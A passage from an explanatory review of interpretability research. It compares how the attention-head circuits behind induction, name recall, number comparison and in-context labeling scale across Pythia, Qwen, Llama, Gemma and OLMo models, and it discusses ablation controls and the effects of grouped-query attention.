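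Some of the differences between sizes could also come from random starting weights. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads six times, on simple stories that sometimes contained a code word to recall later. The method identified four to six heads, depending on the run. In one run they were all in the first of the eight layers, and in the others they were in the last three layers. Xu had only one training run for each of the larger models. For Pythia, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tracks how attention heads learn to handle ambiguous words, describes nine additional runs per model with different random seeds. Researchers could use these runs to measure how much circuit size varies when the architecture stays the same.

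Xu found that 17% to 19% of heads did identifiable specialized work in models of 124M, 160M and 410M parameters. This suggests that a fixed share of any added heads becomes specialized, but the search method weakens the evidence. Xu looked for specialists only among the top-ranked 30 of 144 heads or 80 of 384, so the share couldn't exceed 20.8%. A second method without this limit gave about 18% for the two Pythia models but 26%, 5% and 27% for the three 1B-class models.

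### Grouped-query attention

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a much sharper contrast and attributes it to the design of the attention layer. Venkatesh compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, removing heads greedily, most important first, until the model has lost 80% of its performance on a task. On random sequences with a repeated pair, this took 22 heads in Pythia 1.4B and 28 in Pythia 6.9B, but only 2 to 6 ablations in the Qwen2.5 models.

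Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, which saves memory. While a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In standard attention every head has its own. In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. If a layer has *h* heads and $n_{kv}$ sets, each set serves $r = h/n_{kv}$ heads, and head *i* computes

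$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^T}{\sqrt{d_{head}}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor$$

where $\lfloor i/r \rfloor$ means *i*/*r* rounded down. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, 28 heads share four sets, so seven heads use each one.

Heads in the same group can still attend to different tokens because their queries differ, and each has its own output matrix. They could even form the opposite pair from the regression task, with the same keys and values but opposite queries and outputs. But all the heads in a group receive the same value vector from a given token, so together they can't carry more information from it than that vector holds. Venkatesh argues that this makes each shared set a bottleneck for all of its heads.

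However, the counts for the two families aren't comparable, because an ablation in Qwen2.5 removes the shared values and so silences the whole group. The name task results show this. In each Qwen2.5 model, the five highest-scoring heads all belong to one group, as they would if removing any of them had the same effect. For the induction task, the next table gives the largest number of heads that the ablations could have silenced, assuming each ablation hit a different group.

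| Model | Total heads | Heads per key–value set | Ablations for 80% damage | Heads silenced | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 1 | 22 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 28 | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 336 | 7 | 2 | up to 14 | up to 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 336 | 6 | 6 | up to 36 | up to 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 7 | 6 | up to 42 | up to 5.4% |

The two families may overlap when counted this way. In the table, the number of heads involved in induction rose from 22 to 28 as Pythia grew, but their share of all heads fell by about half. This qualifies Venkatesh's claim that induction became more spread out in larger models.

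The induction test may also suit small models poorly. Venkatesh found no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M, which did worse than random guessing on these sequences. But the same model was right at least 92.9% of the time on Makou and colleagues' copying task, which repeats five words instead of one. Counts from such different tests don't form a single curve of circuit size against model size.

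### Testing the explanation

Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, so isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

The largest effects came from ablating the first layer. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, a single ablation there broke the name task, and removing all of the layer's attention heads lowered accuracy on simple facts, such as the capital of France, by 97% and 93% respectively. Venkatesh interprets this as a circuit that has collapsed to one bottleneck. But every later layer can use the first layer's output, so removing part of the first layer might disrupt almost anything the model does. Two unrelated tasks failed after ablations in the same layer, as we would expect from general damage.

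This damage can be large. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing all sixteen first-layer heads raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.71 to 3.96, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of more than nine. Removing just the four heads that retrieved the code word reduced accuracy on that task almost as much as removing all sixteen, but raised the loss on ordinary text only to 1.82, which is good evidence of a specific circuit. Venkatesh's controls removed heads in other layers, which did no harm. A better control would remove a different group of heads in the first layer, or measure how well the damaged model still predicts ordinary text.

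Even if removing a component greatly reduces performance on a task, the component may not be specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. For most of the tasks, removing the task's own circuit hurt performance more than removing random components. But removing another task's circuit hurt almost as much as removing the task's own. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one extraction method and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, so this isn't direct evidence about first-layer heads, but it shows that an ablation needs a comparison with other tasks.

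The two extraction methods that Li and Subramani used also found different circuits for the same task. These circuits shared only 23% of their combined components, while circuits that one method found for two different tasks shared 56%. Tigges and colleagues used one of these two methods, so a study with a different method might have found a different relation between circuit size and model size.

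The first-layer objection doesn't apply to every Qwen2.5 result. In Qwen2.5 0.5B, the name task depended on heads in the last layer, and in the larger Qwen2.5 models the heads with induction-like attention were in the middle layers. So Qwen2.5 may really concentrate these tasks in fewer groups, but it's unclear whether grouped-query attention is the reason. Pythia 1B, which has standard attention, lost 94% of its induction accuracy when Xu removed three heads, so concentration doesn't require grouped queries. Other model families show that grouped queries aren't enough to cause it either.

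The number of ablations needed to break a model also depends on the prompts. Breaking Pythia 6.9B took 4 ablations on facts that this model knew, but 93 on a smaller set of easier facts that all three Pythia models knew. On the name task, the three models needed 5, 2 and 3 ablations in order of size, so the number did not grow with model size. This doesn't contradict Tigges and colleagues, since a growing circuit can still have a weak point whose removal breaks it.

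### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, compared model families on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They tested four Qwen models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, and each model answered at least 98% of the questions correctly. They ran each model on a question whose answer is "No", then replaced one head's output at the last token with the output that head gives when the two numbers are swapped. The head's score is the share of the gap between the "No" and "Yes" runs that the replacement closes.

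| Model | Total heads | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 448 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 576 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,152 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 784 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,024 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 672 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a circuit built around one or two heads, while Llama and Gemma spread the comparison over many. Qwen3 4B has more than twice as many heads as Qwen3 1.7B, but they identified one main head in it and two in the smaller model. The two main heads in Qwen2.5 3B read from the same earlier head, but one mainly drives a neuron that favors "Yes" and the other a neuron that favors "No".

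The scores support the conclusion for Gemma better than for Llama, whose strongest head stands out at least as clearly as the one in Qwen2.5 7B. The evidence for Llama comes from a different measurement, in which Bhardia and colleagues projected the residual stream onto its two main directions of variation. In the Qwen models, "Yes" and "No" prompts overlapped before the main heads and separated after them. In Llama they had already separated two layers before the strongest head, and in Gemma they began to separate about seven layers before it. This suggests that the strongest heads in Llama and Gemma pass on an answer the model has already computed. The projection doesn't show that the Qwen heads compute the answer themselves, because the information could already be present in directions that vary less.

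Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B also use grouped-query attention, so sharing keys and values doesn't by itself confine a task to one or two heads. Both models were instruction-tuned, which is another difference between the families.

### Heads that are weak alone and strong together

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, analyzed three more models that use grouped queries: Qwen3 4B, SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each prompt labels a list of sentences with invented words, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence to label. The model must work out what the labels mean from the examples. All three models use the same sequence of operations, but in different heads and layers. In Qwen3 4B, the sequence works as follows.

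1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence to the position of its label.
2. At the end of the prompt, the model represents the class of the new sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, attend to the labels whose stored class matches that of the new sentence and copy them.
4. About two dozen heads, the "brakes", lower the label that appeared most recently, which the readers would otherwise favor.

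If no label has appeared twice, the readers attend mostly to the first position in the prompt, so the model favors no label. Otherwise, this is an induction circuit that matches classes instead of tokens.

Gao and Gao measured the lead of the right label in nats, where a lead of 1 nat means that the right label is about 2.7 times as likely as the other. Removing any single reader from Qwen3 4B lowered the lead by at most 0.09 nats. Removing 20 readers together lowered it by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. Removing the brakes raised it by 1.39. In Llama 3.2, removing any single head in layers 16 to 27 changed the lead by at most 0.12 nats, and for 271 of those 288 heads the change was less than 0.03. Yet removing the 20 strongest readers together lowered the lead by 0.56, and removing the 24 strongest brakes raised it by 1.90.

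The readers could be weak copies that add up, like the eight heads in the made-up example that each added 1 to a logit. Gao and Gao argue that Qwen3 4B would need many of them because no head adds more than 0.2 nats to the answer directly. A lead of 1.3 nats therefore needs at least seven heads. They also trained a tiny transformer, with four layers of eight heads, on a similar task. It needed only one or two readers because each of its heads could write strongly enough.

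If the readers were copies, a few amplified ones should replace the rest. Doubling the output of three readers raised the lead by 0.40 nats with rare-word labels. But when Gao and Gao removed the other seventeen, the lead fell by 0.89, and multiplying the output of the remaining three by four made up only about half of the loss. Multiplying it by eight made things worse. The other readers therefore seem to supply something that these three lack, which suggests that the role is partly split among the readers. However, scaling a head's output by four takes the model outside the range it was trained on, so some readers could still be near-copies.

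### One family at four sizes

Gao and Gao repeated the search for readers and brakes in four sizes of Qwen3, removing the heads in roughly the upper half of each network one at a time. They counted a head as a reader if removing it reliably lowered the lead.

| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads tested | 288 | 288 | 640 | 640 |
| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Readers as a share of heads tested | 24% | 17% | 14% | 16% |
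| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Strongest reader's share of the lead | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Lead with swapped word labels, in nats | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

All four sizes have readers, brakes and a signal for repeated labels. The 4B and 8B models have more readers than the two smaller models, and each reader does a smaller share of the work. This could be the same job spread over more heads, but the number of readers also changes between models with the same number of layers and heads. It falls from 70 in the 0.6B model to 48 in the 1.7B model, and rises from 89 in the 4B model to 103 in the 8B model.

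Unexpectedly, the models in each pair also have some heads with the same role in the same positions. The 4B and 8B models have the same five strongest readers and the same five strongest brakes, by layer and head number. The two smaller models share their strongest brake and nine reader positions. In Xu's experiment, by contrast, six runs with different starting weights mostly used different heads. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the match comes from the starting weights, the order of the training data or the task.

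The last row of the table concerns prompts with misleading labels, such as "food" for sentences about animals and "animal" for sentences about food. A model can follow either the examples or the meanings of the words. The smallest model was evenly split between the two, and the largest clearly followed the examples. According to Gao and Gao, all four models use the same parts, but the readers' influence grows faster with model size than the influence of the words' meanings, which the brakes also suppress more strongly in larger models. A change in behavior between two sizes therefore needn't come from a change in the algorithm, even if it looks like a new ability.

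A model can lack part of the circuit. OLMo-2 1B never developed readers that distinguish the two classes, and it never learned the task. The smaller Qwen3 0.6B did both, so the number of parameters doesn't determine which algorithm a model learns.

### Why head count stays tangled up with everything else

In these families, larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than the number of heads. From Pythia 70M to 410M, the number of heads per layer doubles while the head size stays at 64, but the number of layers also quadruples, which gives the model more room for composition. Pythia 1B has fewer heads per layer than 410M, each four times as large. Larger models also have wider MLPs, which could take over work that heads do in smaller ones, and a wider residual stream, which leaves more room for separate features. The Pythia models are at least trained on the same text, whereas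 comparisons between Pythia, Qwen, Llama and OLMo also involve different training data.

Pythia 410M and 1.4B have the same number of layers and heads but different widths, as do the two pairs of Qwen3 models. Comparing the models in each pair can show what changes without extra heads, such as the number of readers in Qwen3, but not what extra heads do.

Pythia 1B and 1.4B come closest to differing only in their number of heads. They have the same residual width and training data, and the larger model has 16 heads per layer instead of 8. Its circuit for copying words has more than twice as many connections. But it also has eight more layers, and its heads are half the size, so either difference could account for the larger circuit.
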